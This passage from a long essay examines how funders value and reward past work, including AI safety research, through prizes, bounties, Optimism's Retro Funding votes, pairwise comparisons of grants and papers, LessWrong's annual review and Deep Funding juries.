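Later tests make the winning tasks even harder to value. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that on six of the 11 tasks, performance fell as models grew but recovered in still larger ones. A funder who paid for a warning that bigger models would keep getting worse might decide those six tasks were worth less than she had thought. But McKenzie and colleagues note that the tasks helped researchers discover these reversals, which made them more cautious about predicting how larger models will behave. A funder who cared about that might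 pay more than $5,000.

### Paying for challenges to a funder's views

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had recommended a $49,500 grant to support the Inverse Scaling Prize. In 2023 it ran its own contest for new arguments that could change its views about when AI might transform the world and how likely that was to end in catastrophe. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports that the contest drew 135 submissions. Six winners shared $225,000, with two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000.

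The judges didn't necessarily agree with the winners. They liked some essays for arguing clearly for a conclusion they rejected, which made it easier for others to respond. Jason Schukraft later said in a comment that the winning entries hadn't moved the judges' views "a ton". If an essay's value depends on whether it changes a funder's decisions, these may have been worth much less than their prizes. They may have been worth more if they helped other people think clearly about AI risk. One reader complained that hardly anyone would know what to do with the results without knowing which arguments the judges had found useful.

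Schukraft also wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners, and he added in the comments that other Open Philanthropy employees could have too. Who won a $50,000 prize therefore depended partly on who judged.

At the same time, Open Philanthropy announced a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 project in which forecasters and experts estimated risks to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Open Philanthropy gave the award because it considered the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. The funding was fully retroactive, since Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament itself.

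Even so, the tournament was probably worth more than $75,000 to Open Philanthropy. In December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, Open Philanthropy had recommended grants of $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research. If the tournament helped persuade it to make those grants, the institute had already received a much larger reward for the same work.

### What a bounty reveals

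Suppose the first funder in the earlier example, who values the safety paper at $40,000, posts a bounty of $25,000 and somebody delivers the paper. Outsiders learn that she was willing to pay at least $25,000, but not whether her limit was $25,000, $40,000 or $4 million.

A paid bounty gives some information about costs, because at least one person thought the work was worth attempting for the money. But that person may have had other reasons to do the research. And if three teams each spend $15,000 competing for a $25,000 bounty that goes only to the first to finish, they spend $45,000 in total.

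An unclaimed bounty is harder to interpret. The amount may be too low for the risk of failure. A $60,000 bounty is enough to justify a $12,000 attempt with a one-in-five chance of success, but if the chance is one in a hundred, the bounty would have to be $1.2 million. Or the right people may never have heard about the offer, in which case a larger bounty wouldn't help unless it brought publicity.

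The funder can get some idea of which explanation is right by finding out what people did. If many tried and failed, the problem is probably hard. If many read the terms and decided not to try, the price may be too low, or they may have expected to fail. If hardly anyone read them, the funder should advertise before she concludes anything about the price.

MIRI (2021) offered $200,000 for the first samples of a dataset meant to train models to show more of their inner workings, and another $1 million for the full dataset. According to *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024), MIRI hoped the money might attract someone who could build an organisation to produce the data. In March 2023 MIRI replaced its $20,000 prizes for new samples with an offer of $10 per step for the same kind of work, and in May 2024 it shut down the project. The original offer is evidence of how much MIRI hoped the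 dataset would be worth in 2021, but it isn't a price for finished research.

AI companies use bounties to find weaknesses in their safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the top reward in its biology bounty programme from $25,000 to $50,000 and said it might pay smaller amounts for partial successes (OpenAI, 2026). The new reward shows that OpenAI was willing to pay at least $50,000 for a finding that meets its terms, though such a finding might help prevent far greater harm. The increase alone doesn't show whether OpenAI had come to value the findings more or needed to offer more money to attract testers. Only people OpenAI accepts can take part, so if nobody claimed the reward, one reason could be that OpenAI hadn't admitted someone able to earn it.

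## Optimism's Retro Funding rounds

Optimism is a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Its Retro Funding programme paid for software, teaching and other work that had already helped Ethereum or Optimism. In late 2023, 145 voters had to divide 30 million OP, a digital currency, among 643 applicants. Gitcoin's *Optimism RetroPGF 3* (2024) puts that sum at about $90 million. The programme wasn't about AI safety, but few organisers have asked so many people to price so much finished work. ARC's judges, by comparison, shared out $274,000 after reading 197 proposals.

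In their 2021 post, Buterin and the Optimism team proposed giving free software something like a startup's funding cycle, with a large payment at the end for projects that succeed, because they thought finished work was easier to judge. To pay for this, the team pledged all its profits from sequencing (ordering users' transactions for a fee), though it had not yet made any. Optimism later committed 20% of its OP tokens as well, according to RetroPGF Hub's *RetroPGF 2*.

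After the first round, Optimism adopted the principle that "impact = profit", meaning that a project should get as much value out of Optimism as it puts in. Suppose one programming library has been worth 100,000 OP to Optimism and its author has already received 60,000 OP in grants, while another has been worth 50,000 OP and has earned nothing. The first author should then get 40,000 OP and the second 50,000 OP, even though the second library is less valuable. So even if voters had applied the principle perfectly, the payments would have measured each project's unpaid value, not its total value.

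Voters often didn't know what funding a project had already received. Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* (2024), the organisers' review of the third round, reports that the application form asked about grants and donations but not about venture capital. Voters also disagreed about whether venture capital should count.

| Round | Date | Money | Voters | Projects | What people voted on, and how the votes counted |
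|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021 | $1 million | About 24 | – | Projects; quadratic voting |
| 2 | 2023 | 10 million OP | 70 | 195 | Projects; average |
| 3 | November–December 2023 | 30 million OP | 145 | 643 | Projects; median, with at least 17 votes |
| 4 | June–July 2024 | 10 million OP | 108 | 229 | 16 metrics; median with a cap |
| 5 | From August 2024 | Up to 8 million OP | – | – | – |
| 6 | From September 2024 | Up to 3.5 million OP | – | – | Governance projects |
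| Season 7 | 2025 | – | – | – | Algorithms that set the payments |

The budgets come from Optimism's list of past rounds, except for Round 4's, which comes from Optimism's *Retro Funding Round 4*. The count of 24 voters in Round 1 is Buterin's, as quoted in P2P Foundation's *Optimism*, and the count of 70 in Round 2 comes from LXDAO's analysis of the public data. The figures for voters and projects in Round 4 come from the dataset used to compare the voting rules in *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025).

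### From averages to medians

In the first three rounds, each voter divided a number of tokens among the projects. The organisers turned the votes for each project into a score and paid the project

budget × (its score) / (the sum of all scores).

Only the way the score was calculated changed from round to round. Round 1 used the sum of the square roots of the votes (the quadratic method). Round 2 used the plain sum, which gives the same shares as an average over all voters. Round 3 used the median vote.

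Adding up the votes gives each voter a lot of power. If all 70 people voted in Round 2, each controlled about 143,000 OP and could send it all to a friend's project without convincing anyone else. Taking the median prevents this, because a huge vote counts no more than any other vote above the middle. But most voters skip most projects, and counting those skips as zeros would make almost every median zero. Optimism therefore counted only the votes cast on each project and required at least 17 of them.

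Because blanks were ignored, a voter could lower a project's score by giving it a tiny amount but not by leaving it blank. Suppose 20 people vote for a project, ten giving 10,000 OP and ten giving 50,000. The median is 30,000. If five supporters of rival projects then give it 1 OP each, the median falls to 10,000. The project loses two-thirds of its score, even though all five formally voted for it.

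Yu, Gao and colleagues call this a phantom vote attack in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025). It also works on an average that ignores blanks, but less well. In the same example, the average would fall from 30,000 to 24,000. The median drops further because the low and high votes are far apart, and attackers can look for projects with such gaps.

The 17-vote minimum created a bigger jump. A project with 16 votes of 40,000 OP received nothing, but a seventeenth vote of 1 OP would have given it a score of 40,000.

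Briman and colleagues checked each rule for seven desirable properties, such as never leaving a voter worse off for taking part. Round 2's rule had five of them, Round 4's had one and Round 3's had none. Under all four rules, some voters could gain by voting dishonestly. But one invented counterexample is enough for a rule to fail, so the results don't show how often the rules went wrong in practice.

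Yu and colleagues, whose work the Optimism Foundation partly funded, simulated 10,000 rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects. Individual dishonest voters distorted the results about ten times as much under the average rule as under the median rule. When groups of projects colluded, both rules did far worse than quadratic voting, with distortion scores above 9,000 compared with about 0.25.

Yu and colleagues tentatively recommend quadratic voting for this reason, but the last comparison is weak because they varied the colluders' strategy by rule. The colluders split their votes evenly under quadratic voting but put almost all of them on their own projects under the other two rules, which may explain part of the large gap.

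Briman and colleagues recommend a different kind of median. A plain median is hard to manipulate, but the medians of several hundred projects rarely add up to the budget, so the organisers have to rescale them. A voter can then help one project by lowering the medians of others. The proposed rule avoids rescaling by adding artificial votes and adjusting them until the medians add up to exactly the budget. It is incentive-compatible if each voter wants the result to be as close as possible to her own ideal division. In simulations, bribing voters was harder under this rule than under Optimism's, but Briman and colleagues acknowledge that its advantage over the existing medians was often modest.

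### Sixteen hours for 643 projects

The organisers were more worried about the workload than about manipulation. Between Rounds 2 and 3, the number of projects more than tripled while the number of voters only doubled. Before the vote began, small groups of voters had to review 1,035 applications reported for breaking the rules. They excluded 967, many of them spam.

In a survey by Optimism, the median voter reported spending 16 hours on Round 3, enough for 90 seconds on each of the 643 projects. Voters didn't have to judge every project, but giving each one 17 votes would have taken 10,931 votes, or about 75 per voter. Sixteen hours allows 13 minutes for each of those votes, if no time goes to learning the rules or attending meetings. Someone might be able to judge software they already use in 13 minutes, but a technical safety paper would take much longer.

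Some voters did far more, including one who reported spending hundreds of hours. Another voter felt guilty from the start about not having enough time. Most voters seem to have preferred rough judgements on many projects to careful judgements on a few, an approach they nicknamed "spray and pray".

Optimism was also unhappy with how evenly the voters had spread the money. A project in the top 1% received about 300,000 OP, six or seven times the median recipient's 45,000, and the organisers thought this gap was too small to reflect how much more the best projects had achieved. The use of medians was part of the cause, since they tend to narrow the differences between projects, as *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* notes.

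Hurried voting would narrow the gaps between projects' awards even under a plain average. Suppose one of 100 projects deserves 11% of the money, and each voter allocates half her tokens according to good evidence and the other half at random. The project gets 11% of the first half and, on average, 1% of the second, so it ends up with 6% of the total, about half of what it deserves. Adding a thousand voters of the same kind wouldn't help, because their random allocations would still average out to an equal split. Each voter would have to guess less, which takes time.

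Voters also seem to have given too little weight to team size. The top recipient, Protocol Guild, got 660,000 OP for more than 100 full-time contributors, or about 6,000 OP each. The 112 people who applied as individuals got about 15,000 OP each. If voters give similar amounts to every application regardless of team size, a team can gain by splitting up, as long as each part still reaches 17 votes. A five-person safety team could likewise submit the chapters of one paper separately.

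### Popularity and self-interest

The 17-vote minimum turned Round 3 into what several voters called a popularity contest. Applicants who feared missing the minimum sent mass messages to voters. Voters in a small poll, which Optimism calls unrepresentative, had each received more than 15 private messages. One participant noticed that well-known projects had the opposite incentive. Once a project was sure of 17 votes, another lukewarm supporter could only lower its median, so its team did best by contacting only people who loved it.

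Voters chose which applications to look at. Some voted for projects they already knew and liked, and left the unfamiliar ones blank. Of the 643 projects, 501 received money. The other 142 may have been worthless, or too few people may have read their applications, and the results don't show which.

Optimism tried to share out the work by letting voters publish lists of proposed payments for others to copy, so that an expert in one area could review its projects for everyone else. But anyone with a vote could make a list, and most of the 20 most popular lists gave no clear reasons for their amounts. Voters could include their own projects and were advised to disclose this, but Optimism found that a handful abused the rule to promote themselves.

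Stricter disclosure wouldn't fully solve this. Optimism observes that experts in a field usually work in it and have ties to some applicants. Even voters without a direct stake tend to favour work like their own. Buterin's *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021) notes that every major winner in the first round was a technology project, although translations and other non-technical work were eligible. It attributes this partly to the choice of voters.

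That makes the choice of voters about as important as the voting rule. Optimism's members have debated whether voters should be more like senators, with deep knowledge of the network, or whether almost anyone who has participated significantly should get a vote. According to Gitcoin's *Optimism RetroPGF*, Optimism has also tried guest voters to study other ways of choosing judges.

Testing whether voters choose the right amounts requires knowing what those amounts are. Briman and colleagues could do this in a simulation because they invented the correct division and gave each voter a noisy version of it. Averages and quadratic voting came closest to the correct division, ahead of the rule the researchers recommend. But the simulated voters made independent errors. In a real round, voters copy from the same lists, so a mistake on a popular list affects many votes.

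### Paying for measured use

The organisers concluded that people couldn't keep judging hundreds of very different projects one at a time. They were also disappointed that the fifth of projects that brought in the most fees had received only 5% of the Round 3 money. Round 4 therefore covered only applications running on Optimism and related networks, and people voted on what to measure instead of on the projects. Cervone (2024) explains in *A deeper dive on the impact metrics for Optimism Retro Funding 4* that each voter chose weights for 16 metrics, which the organisers then applied to every project. His company, Open Source Observer, supplied the data.

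In a simplified example, voters divide money between two projects by weighting two metrics, users and fees. Project A has 60% of the users and generates 20% of the fees, and project B has 40% of the users and generates 80% of the fees. A voter who puts 75% weight on users and 25% on fees is in effect voting to give A half of the money. A voter with the opposite weights gives A 30%. According to Briman and colleagues, the organisers then took the median across voters, limited the largest payments, removed the smallest and shared the leftover money among the remaining projects.

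This saved voters a lot of reading and kept them from favouring a friend's project directly, though they could still choose the metric on which it did best. They could also no longer reward anything the 16 metrics missed.

Payments were much less equal in Round 4 than in Round 3. According to Optimism's *Retro Funding 4*, the top 20% of applicants received around 70% of the money and the median project got 13,000 OP. The average payment was more than three times the median, whereas in Round 3 it had been about a third higher. The new rule is one possible reason, but three-quarters of the projects in Round 4 were also new to the programme, and the use of applications may be more unequal than the value of the libraries, courses and events in Round 3.

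In Season 7, the organisers moved further away from judging projects. They wrote several complete formulas for turning usage data into payments, and people voted on the formulas. *Retro Funding S7*, by Cervone (cerv1.eth), describes this as "metrics-driven, humans-in-the-loop". One set of formulas paid applications for activity on the network and growth in user deposits. Another part of the programme rewarded compilers, debuggers and other developer tools.

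Builders can game such numbers in obvious ways. In Round 3, applicants reported their own figures, and many chose flattering ones that nobody could check. One voter accused a project of listing the money it had already received while hiding the OP it was due to receive a year later. The later rounds used public transaction records, which are much harder to falsify, but a genuine transaction may still have no useful purpose. For example, a developer could spend $1,000 on 100,000 pointless transactions with her own application, at one cent each. If this raised her award by $5,000, she would make $4,000. She could also borrow money and deposit it while the organisers are measuring.

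The simulations don't show how much of this happened, because both studies modelled dishonest voters rather than builders who inflate their figures. Briman and colleagues expect that voting on metrics may reduce both manipulation and the voters' workload, but they leave it to later research to test this.

### The pause in 2026

On 8 January 2026, Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced that Retro Funding would not run for at least 12 months. Optimism wanted to concentrate on its own software and business customers. It had found that coordinating many separate teams was inefficient and that the teams lost track of each other's work. The Optimism Foundation's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) adds that letting the community allocate money no longer suits the organisation's strategy.

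About 775 million OP was still in reserve for the programme. The Foundation promised to propose another use for some or all of it before the season ended in June. GFX Labs, an organisation that votes on Optimism's affairs, criticised the Foundation for changing its goals too often in other grant programmes, but agreed with the pause.

None of these reasons implies that the voters had valued projects badly, and Optimism says it learned a lot from the experiment. But the pause weakens the incentive that retroactive funding depends on. Someone who wrote free software in 2025 hoping to be paid in 2026 had no round to enter. In a January discussion of Optimism's *Season 9 Governance Fund Missions*, one applicant complained that nobody had answered their letters since November and that their project was still listed as enrolled in Season 7. A safety funder who changed strategy after one generous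 round would likewise give researchers good reason not to count on the next.

### What a safety funder could copy

Evaluators' time would also limit retroactive funding for safety research. If a funder wanted five people to spend four hours on each of 100 papers, the work would take 2,000 hours, or 125 evaluators at the 16 hours each that was typical in Round 3. A minimum of 17 readers per paper would require 425 evaluators. There may not be that many people who can judge a technical safety paper, and many of those who can will have worked with its authors.

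The funder can accept fewer papers, pay evaluators to spend more time or settle for fewer opinions on each paper. She can also assign the reading, so that no paper fails just because its authors are unknown. Adding evaluators who only skim is the least useful option, because their guesses make the payments more alike, no matter how many evaluators there are. With only five careful readers, a median would still protect against one overly generous friend, but two hostile readers could greatly reduce a paper's payment if the other three disagreed.

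Usage metrics mostly don't carry over to AI safety research. Optimism earns fees when people use applications on its network, and the network publicly records every transaction, so the organisers could measure something close to what Optimism wanted. A safety funder wants to prevent harm, and AI companies can adopt a safety method without telling anyone. The funder could reasonably count the users of an open-source tool for testing models, provided she watched for fake ones, but she would have no users to count for a paper that persuaded a company to abandon a dangerous training method.

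## Votes and pairwise comparisons of past research

When research has no users to count, a funder can ask people who know the field which of two papers did more good, and how many times more. These pairwise comparisons don't require evaluators to put a dollar figure on anything. Nuño Sempere tried them on AI safety grants in 2022 and found that people often contradicted each other and themselves.

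### Nine grants and six researchers

Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers to compare the nine grants of over $10,000 that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI. The grants included $100,000 for AI Impacts, $429,770 for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI and $1,145,000 for safety research at UC Berkeley. He chose friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted and who already knew something about the grants.

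They had to estimate each grant's counterfactual value with hindsight. If another funder would have paid for a project anyway, Open Philanthropy's grant achieved little, however good the research was. A retroactive funder who wants to reward the research itself would instead have to estimate the value of the research, whether or not someone else would have funded it.

Most of the researchers estimated the value of the grants in two ways. They used an app to compare pairs of grants, entering how many times as valuable one was as the other. They could answer with a range they were 90% sure of, such as 1 to 10. They also compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, and the reference grants with one year of Paul Christiano's work.

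Researchers often gave incompatible answers under the two methods. Five researchers used both methods on nine grants, producing 45 pairs of ranges, and in 19 of those pairs (42%) the ranges did not overlap. If each range had a 90% chance of containing the true value, both ranges in a pair would contain it at least 80% of the time, so we would expect at most 20% of pairs not to overlap.

After seeing their two sets of estimates, the researchers each gave a best guess. One attributed 71% of the nine grants' total value to the Oxford grant, 3.3 times as much as to the next best. Many of the others also attributed most of the value to a single grant and thought several were close to worthless. The researchers disagreed about whether some grants could have done harm.

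About a month later, Sempere held an hour-long discussion of the grants and asked for new estimates. Most of the new ranges overlapped. For one grant, the only values included in all six researchers' ranges were those from 48 to 54. Overlap is fairly weak evidence of agreement, since one of those six ranges ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and would overlap with almost anything. One researcher had also only read the notes of the discussion, and the summaries aren't directly comparable because they use means for the earlier estimates and medians for the later ones.

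The discussion probably brought the researchers' estimates closer together, but they may have deferred to whoever sounded most confident. Sempere considers their agreement a weak sign of accuracy and suggests having a separate group make its own estimates as a check. He had also given all six researchers a briefing that included some of his opinions, which could have influenced them.

The whole exercise took 20 to 40 hours of work. Sempere guessed that at this rate, the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time workers could evaluate the 300 to 1,000 grants that effective altruists make each year. But for important decisions, he recommended slower methods in which evaluators spell out how a project is supposed to have its effect.

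### A forum comment against information theory

An earlier experiment produced even larger disagreements. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers each spent one to two hours comparing 15 pieces of writing, which ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's paper founding information theory. Four of the researchers later took part in the grants experiment.

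The researchers ranked the works in roughly the same order but disagreed widely about how much more valuable some were than others. Fin Moorhouse thought the best work was about 130,000 times as valuable as the worst, while Gavin Leech put the ratio at about 4 trillion. In the comments, Leech defended rating the book *Superintelligence* 100 billion times as valuable as a short wiki article, arguing that the book had 100,000 times as many readers, covered an issue 1,000 times as important and made 1,000 times as many new points.

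Another participant, Linch Zhang, commented that he had very little intuition for the value of past research unless he had thought hard about it. He thought that most of the impact of research depends on whether a particular event happened, such as a funder making a better decision because of a report. An evaluator who doesn't know whether it happened can be wrong by a factor of thousands.

The researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin rated one work 33 times as valuable as another when he compared them directly, but his comparisons through two intermediate works implied that it was 400 times as valuable. Leech, who was trying hard to be consistent, rated one work 10 times as valuable as another directly but 50,000 times as valuable indirectly. The app's sorting method prevented anyone from ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, but it did not ensure that the ratios were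 consistent.

### Turning comparisons into values

Suppose a judge compares three safety papers. She says that A is worth 3 times as much as B, B is worth 4 times as much as C, and A is worth 6 times as much as C. Her first two answers imply that A is worth 12 times as much as C, so no set of values can match all three answers.

An organiser can look for the values that come closest. She first takes logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the logarithms of the papers' values, the judge has said that *a* − *b* = ln 3, *b* − *c* = ln 4 and *a* − *c* = ln 6. The organiser then chooses *a*, *b* and *c* to make

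(*a* − *b* − ln 3)² + (*b* − *c* − ln 4)² + (*a* − *c* − ln 6)²

as small as possible. This is the method of least squares. The direct and indirect answers for A and C differ by a factor of 2, and least squares spreads that discrepancy evenly over the three comparisons. Each ratio therefore changes by the cube root of 2, or about 1.26.

| Comparison | Judge's ratio | Fitted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 2.38 |
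| B to C | 4 | 3.17 |
| A to C | 6 | 7.56 |

The fitted ratios are consistent, since 2.38 times 3.17 equals 7.56, apart from rounding. With logarithms, it also doesn't matter how the organiser words the question, because "A is 3 times B" and "B is a third of A" produce the same error.

Sempere's app instead took the geometric mean of all the routes between two works (for two numbers, the square root of their product). For A and C, the geometric mean of 6 and 12 is 8.49. Least squares gives a lower figure because it gives more weight to the direct answer than to the indirect one, which combines two judgements and so has two sources of error. Ryan Carey recommended least squares on a logarithmic scale in the comments on the research experiment.

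With 100 papers, a judge needs at least 99 comparisons to connect them all. If she makes exactly 99, she cannot contradict herself, so the organiser learns nothing about how reliable she is. The organiser can ask for some extra comparisons without asking for all 4,950 possible pairs.

Neither method can handle work that did harm, because a negative number has no logarithm. Sempere had this problem in the grants experiment, where some estimates were negative and his averages stopped making sense.

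Even perfectly consistent ratios don't give a price. Values of $7,560, $3,170 and $1,000 for A, B and C have the same ratios as values a thousand times larger, so the organiser has to set the value of one paper by some other means. If she values B at $30,000, A is worth about $71,500 and C about $9,500. If she instead values C at $30,000, A is worth about $227,000.

She could also divide a fixed budget in proportion to the fitted values. Out of $100,000, A would get about $64,400, B $27,100 and C $8,500. These payments would show how the judge ranks the papers, but their total would depend only on the organiser's budget.

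The choice of anchor can matter far more than any inconsistency in the ratios. Sempere made a quick estimate of what the Oxford researchers had achieved. He assumed a 12% chance that somebody builds human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that this happens in Britain if so, and a 90% chance that the company DeepMind does it if so. He also assumed that the Oxford group's work raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Multiplying the three chances by the five-point improvement gives a reduction in existential risk of about 0.16 percentage points. (Sempere's own figure is 0.081, apparently because he multiplied by the initial 50% as well.)

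He also cites an estimate that funders should be willing to pay $100 million to $1 billion to reduce existential risk by 0.01%. At that rate, the Oxford work would be worth between $1.6 billion and $16 billion, while the grant was $429,770. If funders priced every other project relative to the Oxford work, a funder who started from the risk-based value would pay thousands of times as much for each one as a funder who started from the grant.

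### LessWrong's annual review

Users of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, have voted on old posts every year since 2019. Posts are eligible once they are at least 12 months old. Those that get at least two votes in a two-week preliminary round go on to a four-week discussion. Posts that receive at least one written review then enter a two-week final vote.

The final vote uses quadratic voting. Each extra unit of strength for the same post takes one point more than the last. According to *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, a vote of strength 1 takes 1 point, strength 4 takes 10 and strength 9 takes 45. A vote of strength *n* takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points, which is a quadratic function, although one reader objected that it wasn't. With 45 points, a voter can give one post a vote of strength 9 or give 45 posts votes of strength 1.

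If every unit of strength cost the same, a voter would do best by spending all her points on the post where a vote mattered most to her. Because each additional unit costs more than the last, she has a reason to stop buying. Suppose a unit of strength is worth 4 points to her on one post and 9 points on another. She should buy 4 units for the first post and 9 for the second, because a fifth unit for the first would cost 5 points and a tenth for the second would cost 10. Her votes are then in proportion to how much she cares about each post.

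A voter who thinks one post is 1,000 times as valuable as another can give it a vote only nine times as strong. Sempere's researchers routinely reported larger gaps than that. The voting results can therefore show which posts voters liked best, but they would be a poor basis for dividing money in proportion to value.

In the review of posts from 2024, users nominated 671 of the year's 4,826 posts, and 196 of those received a review and a positive total of review votes. The requirement for a written review removes many posts before the final vote, and some of the 475 that dropped out may have done so only because nobody was willing to review them. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that 363 people voted, 135 of whom cast at least six votes, up from the first review, when 59 of 430 eligible users took part.

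Alignment posts usually do well in these reviews. The top two posts in the first review were about alignment. In the 2024 review, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who writes about risks from AI, took first place and had six posts in the top 50. *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* (kave, 2024) describes a collection of past winners in six sections, two of which cover AI strategy and technical AI safety.

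*The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) reports that the six posts with the most preliminary votes all concerned AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect disaster, came first, and Christiano's response, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", came fourth. The two posts can't both be right where they disagree, but voters may have valued both for making people think. That is a good reason to read them, but a funder can't tell from it which post improved anyone's decisions.

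Some authors have received prize money. LessWrong's index of the reviews lists prizes for each year's posts from 2018 to 2021, but none for 2022 or 2023. The Effective Altruism Forum held a similar vote on posts from the first decade of effective altruism. It divided $10,000 among the top posts' authors according to the votes and awarded another $2,500 for the best reviews.

Voters who wait a year or two can find out whether anyone built on an idea, whether its claims held up and whether they still remember it. A year is too short to see most of the harm that safety research is supposed to prevent. Ruby (2024), in *How do we know that "good research" is good?*, distinguishes between knowing that research is good because it works and because good researchers approve of it. He thinks only the second is available for research on aligning AI systems far more capable than people, since nobody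 can yet test the results on such a system. LessWrong's vote mostly measures approval, and it gives more weight to users with more voting power on the forum, which they earn largely through other users' approval of what they write.

Many people who could judge safety research are also not among the voters. A developer who used a paper's method to fix a model, or an official who changed a rule because of it, may never have visited the forum. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* encouraged users to nominate outside work and provided a tool for importing papers, but a LessWrong user still has to know about a paper and care enough to nominate it. In the first review, LessWrong hid authors' names and randomised the order of the results. It has since mostly stopped trying to prevent bias this way and focuses on helping people sort through the posts, so a well-known author may have an advantage.

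LessWrong users can also bet on the outcome. A play-money market on whether "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" would make the top fifty started at 14% and later stood at 24%. With enough traders, such markets could rank posts that hardly anyone had time to review.

### Deep Funding

In Deep Funding, which Buterin announced in 2024, jurors compare a small sample of projects, and competing computer models predict the value of all of them. The models' owners earn money according to how well the models' predictions match the jurors' answers. Deep Funding has so far valued only software that Ethereum relies on, not AI safety research.

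A juror sees two repositories (online folders of a project's code) and says which has been more valuable to Ethereum, and by what factor. The organisers then fit values to the answers, much as in the example with papers A, B and C. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta report using least squares on logarithms for the modelling contest and a variant called Huber loss for a prediction market. Huber loss squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so extreme answers have less influence.

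The choice between least squares and Huber loss can greatly change how much the organisers pay each project. Suppose four jurors say that one project is worth twice as much as another and a fifth says 1,000 times as much. When fitted to the natural logarithms of these ratios, least squares gives a ratio of about 6.9, while Huber loss with a threshold of 1 gives about 2.6.

In the 2025 trial, contestants submitted 30 sets of predictions for 45 repositories, and the winning model determined how to divide the money. The organisers also ran a prediction market on the same comparisons, in which traders bet over $10,000 on what the jurors' answers would imply. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the organisers' 2026 progress report, says that of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three a small loss. The organisers put about $44,000 into the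 market so that people would have someone to trade with, got about $38,000 back, and regard the difference of about $6,000 as the cost of the information.

The next round was to divide $350,000 among 98 repositories and the software they depend on, using market prices. Traders also bet on each project's "originality", the share of its money it should keep. In the organisers' example, a project with 10% of the total value and an originality of 80% would keep $28,000 of its $35,000 and pass $7,000 to the software it was built on. A safety funder could divide a payment in the same way between a paper and the datasets or earlier methods behind it, if jurors could agree on the shares.

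*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports that traders had so far placed only about $1,500 in bets in the new round. The organisers acknowledge that the amount they put into the market affects the final prices. If they put in too much, traders can barely move a price from its starting point, and if too little, prices swing wildly.

### How reliable the jurors were

kronosapiens (2025), in *deepfunding jury analysis*, examined 611 comparisons by 51 jurors, some of Ethereum's main components and some of the more varied software underneath them. On the main components, two jurors who judged the same pair chose the same project 63% of the time. On the more varied software they agreed 89% of the time.

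Jurors who chose at random would agree half the time. If both jurors in a pair independently have the same chance of choosing the better project, 63% agreement implies that each is right about 76% of the time, and 89% implies about 94%. But the 63% figure comes from only 60 pairs of main components with exactly two votes, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 75%. Jurors can also agree because they share a mistake, which would make these estimates of their accuracy too high.

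From the same data, kronosapiens concluded that longer thinking didn't improve decisions, and that organisers should ask jurors for more and faster judgements. The median juror spent 2.8 minutes on each pair of main components. Nobody knew which answers were correct, so the analysis could show only that slower jurors gave similar answers to faster ones. It also estimated thinking time from the gaps between votes, which would include any time jurors spent away from the screen. Someone comparing two technical safety papers would need much more than three minutes just to read them.

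Allan Niemerg, who built a new tool for the jurors, found that they disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects was more valuable. *Lessons from Building Verdict* (Niemerg, 2026) also reports that the median juror's answer was that one project was 5 times as valuable as the other, while the values that best fit all the answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. Niemerg concluded that jurors exaggerated differences about threefold.

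Disagreement alone could explain most of that gap. Suppose 72 jurors say that A is worth five times as much as B, and 28 say that B is worth five times as much as A. Two jurors picked at random will disagree about 40% of the time. The opposite answers partly cancel out, so least squares gives a ratio of about 2 in A's favor, even though every juror chose a ratio of 5. The jurors may all have exaggerated, or one side may have been roughly right and the other wrong.

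A contestant in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* calculated the 45 values that best fit 374 of the comparisons. The mean squared error was still 4.22. Assuming natural logarithms, a typical answer differed from the fitted ratio by a factor of nearly eight. The calculation minimized this error, so a better model of the projects' value could not have removed it.

A single answer could also greatly affect payments. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing code in it. After the organisers combined this rating with the other comparisons, Solidity received about a quarter of the money. The juror may not have intended this result and had no way of seeing it.

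In *Deep Funding*, Gasquez, who competed in the trial, lists unreliable jurors among the trial's main problems and suggests asking them only which project is better. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual method for analysing such answers, assumes that if A is worth four times as much as B, people will choose A four times out of five. This avoids wild multipliers but infers the size of a difference from how often people disagree. If every expert can see that a $60,000 paper is slightly better than a $50,000 one, the model will rate the first as vastly more valuable. The organisers kept the multipliers, partly because they worried that simple choices would spread the money too evenly and reward projects for splitting up.

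### Paying people to predict the jury

Models can still be accurate when the jurors' answers contain random noise. If half the jurors say 2 and half say 8, a contestant penalised for squared errors on a logarithmic scale does best by predicting 4, the geometric mean. But when organisers score the contest on few comparisons, luck can decide who wins.

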